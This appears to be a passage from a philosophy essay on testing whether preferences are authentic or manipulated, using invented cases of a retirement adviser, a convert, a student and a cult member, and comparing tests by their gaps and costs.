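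A different approach is to list the unacceptable methods. Elster never found a definition of autonomy that satisfied him, and he treated it as whatever is left once we remove desires that come from certain faulty mechanisms. Colburn replies that we need a positive account of autonomy to know which mechanisms belong on the list. In practice, an influencer can also use a method that is not on the list. Colburn's own criterion has a similar gap because it excludes only covert influence, so an adviser can still pass if he is open about his visits to Ruth and teaches her to be grateful for them.

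But this kind of examination can meet Spence's condition. Suppose the solicitor will act only if the adviser recorded his visits. An adviser who answered Ruth's questions fairly loses almost nothing by handing over the recordings. One who frightened her about the stairs must give up the sale, change his method or fake the recordings. He might also pressure her by telephone and keep the recorded visits pleasant. Chatbot conversations are normally logged in full, although the company that holds the log may be the influencer.

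Looking into people's lives can itself be intrusive. Enoch discusses women in communities that oppress them, whose preferences may rest on false beliefs, on adaptation or on a sensible choice among bad options. He sees almost insurmountable obstacles to knowing which explanation is correct, and adds that the inquiry needed might be morally unacceptable. Ruth, for example, may not want her solicitor listening to months of private conversation.

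If we judged preferences by the influencer's interests, we would also reject many that people are right to act on. Nearly everyone who sells something gains when a customer wants it, and Ruth may have needed a salesman to show her that the village existed. The salesman's financial interest is a reason to examine what he did, but it isn't enough on its own to dismiss her wish.

### A convert, a student and a cult member

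Three invented people show what the two-sided test and the comparison can and cannot distinguish. Miriam converts to a religion at 40 after two years of reading and attending services. Tom arrives at university disliking statistics, has an excellent teacher and leaves wanting to be a statistician. Leah joins a small spiritual group and within a year wants to give its leader her savings.

Comparing the three with their earlier records gives the same result for each, since none of them wanted these things before. Comparing them with similar people who never met the teacher, the congregation or the leader would probably also show that such people seldom want these things. If the assessor ranks the three by how much they have changed, Tom may look the most suspicious.

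The two-sided test separates Tom from Leah fairly well. Tom still wants to be a statistician when his teacher is away, and he would reconsider if he tried the work and hated it. Enoch describes a cult member who follows the leader's very specific rules to the letter and never second-guesses them. If Leah is like this, she fails both sides of the test. She will not change her mind when shown evidence that the leader has lied, but she will change it overnight if he announces a new rule without giving a reason.

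Tom also changes his mind on his teacher's word, so the assessor has to check how he responds when someone else tells him the same thing. He will accept a correction from a textbook, but Leah may accept one only from the leader. A cleverer leader would encourage members to read widely and argue about diet or the timetable, as long as nobody questioned his authority or his use of their money.

Miriam is harder to classify. She discusses objections to her religion willingly, but none has weakened her faith. If the assessor treats this as fixity, she will reject many sincere believers. If the assessor accepts Miriam's reply that faith does not rest on that sort of evidence, she must decide whether to accept the same reply from Leah. The test gives no result until someone decides what counts as a relevant reason for a religious commitment.

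| | Comparison with an earlier record | Two-sided test | What the assessor still needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, the student | Large change | Probably passes | Little |
| Miriam, the convert | Large change | Depends on which reasons count as relevant | How the congregation treated her |
| Leah, the cult member | Large change | Fails, unless the leader has trained her to seem open | What the leader did and what he gains |

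The groups' methods help distinguish Miriam's case from Leah's. Miriam's congregation told her what membership involved before she joined, and she still sees her old friends. Leah's group told her about the donations only after persuading her to give up her flat. Asking Leah how she feels about this history, as in Christman's test, may not help if the leader has prepared her to be grateful for it.

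Leah may also not want to obey, and may stay only because she has nowhere else to live. Enoch makes a similar point about women in polygamous Mormon communities: it may be rational for them to stay because leaving is unjustly hard. He also allows that a cult member might have chosen, with full responsibility, a much less autonomous life. If Leah knew what she was joining and chose it for that reason, an assessor who rejected her wish to obey would be overriding her own choice. Her later wish to hand over her savings could still have come from the leader.

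### Which tests cover one another's gaps

| Test | What the influencer must do to pass | What it costs him | Authentic preferences it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Change the preference itself instead of coaching answers | High for coaching, and no more than before for a real change | Those of ambivalent people and slow thinkers |
| Time away, or the return of a lost option | Make the preference last without him, or leave people and habits to maintain it | High if the effect fades, low once it has become a habit | Those that need company or support, and second choices |
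| Two-sided test | Train openness on points that do not affect his gain | Low if he knows which reasons the assessor will try | Firm commitments and tastes without stated reasons |
| Earlier record or unexposed group | Start before the record, reach everyone or harden what people already want | High if records are early and detailed | Those that come from learning, recovery or growing older |
| Methods and interests | Hide his methods or give them up | High if he cannot control the evidence | Those that self-interested persuasion happened to awaken |

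Using both hidden questions and time away helps against an influencer with limited resources. He can pass the hidden questions by changing Ruth's preference for a few weeks, and he can pass the time away by drilling her on answers she will remember, but to pass both tests he has to make a real and lasting change. Combining the tests adds little against an influencer who can make such a change.

The earlier record and the two-sided test compensate for each other's errors better. The record raises doubts about Tom, and the two-sided test can remove them. An influencer who hardens an existing wish leaves no trace in the record, but the two-sided test may show that the wish no longer responds to reasons. An influencer who also trains selective openness can still pass both. Knowing the influencer's interests then helps the assessor identify which reasons he would have prepared Ruth to resist.

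Requiring people to pass every test would be a mistake. If 80 per cent of authentic preferences pass each of four tests and the tests' errors are independent, only 41 per cent pass all four. It would be better to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate than as grounds for refusing what someone wants.

Ruth's solicitor could start with last winter's letter and notice that Ruth was determined to stay then. The solicitor could also find out who pays the adviser and how, and ask for his notes of the visits. If he earns his commission only if Ruth signs before the end of the month, the solicitor can skip the floor and the parking space and ask Ruth what would make her wait until spring.
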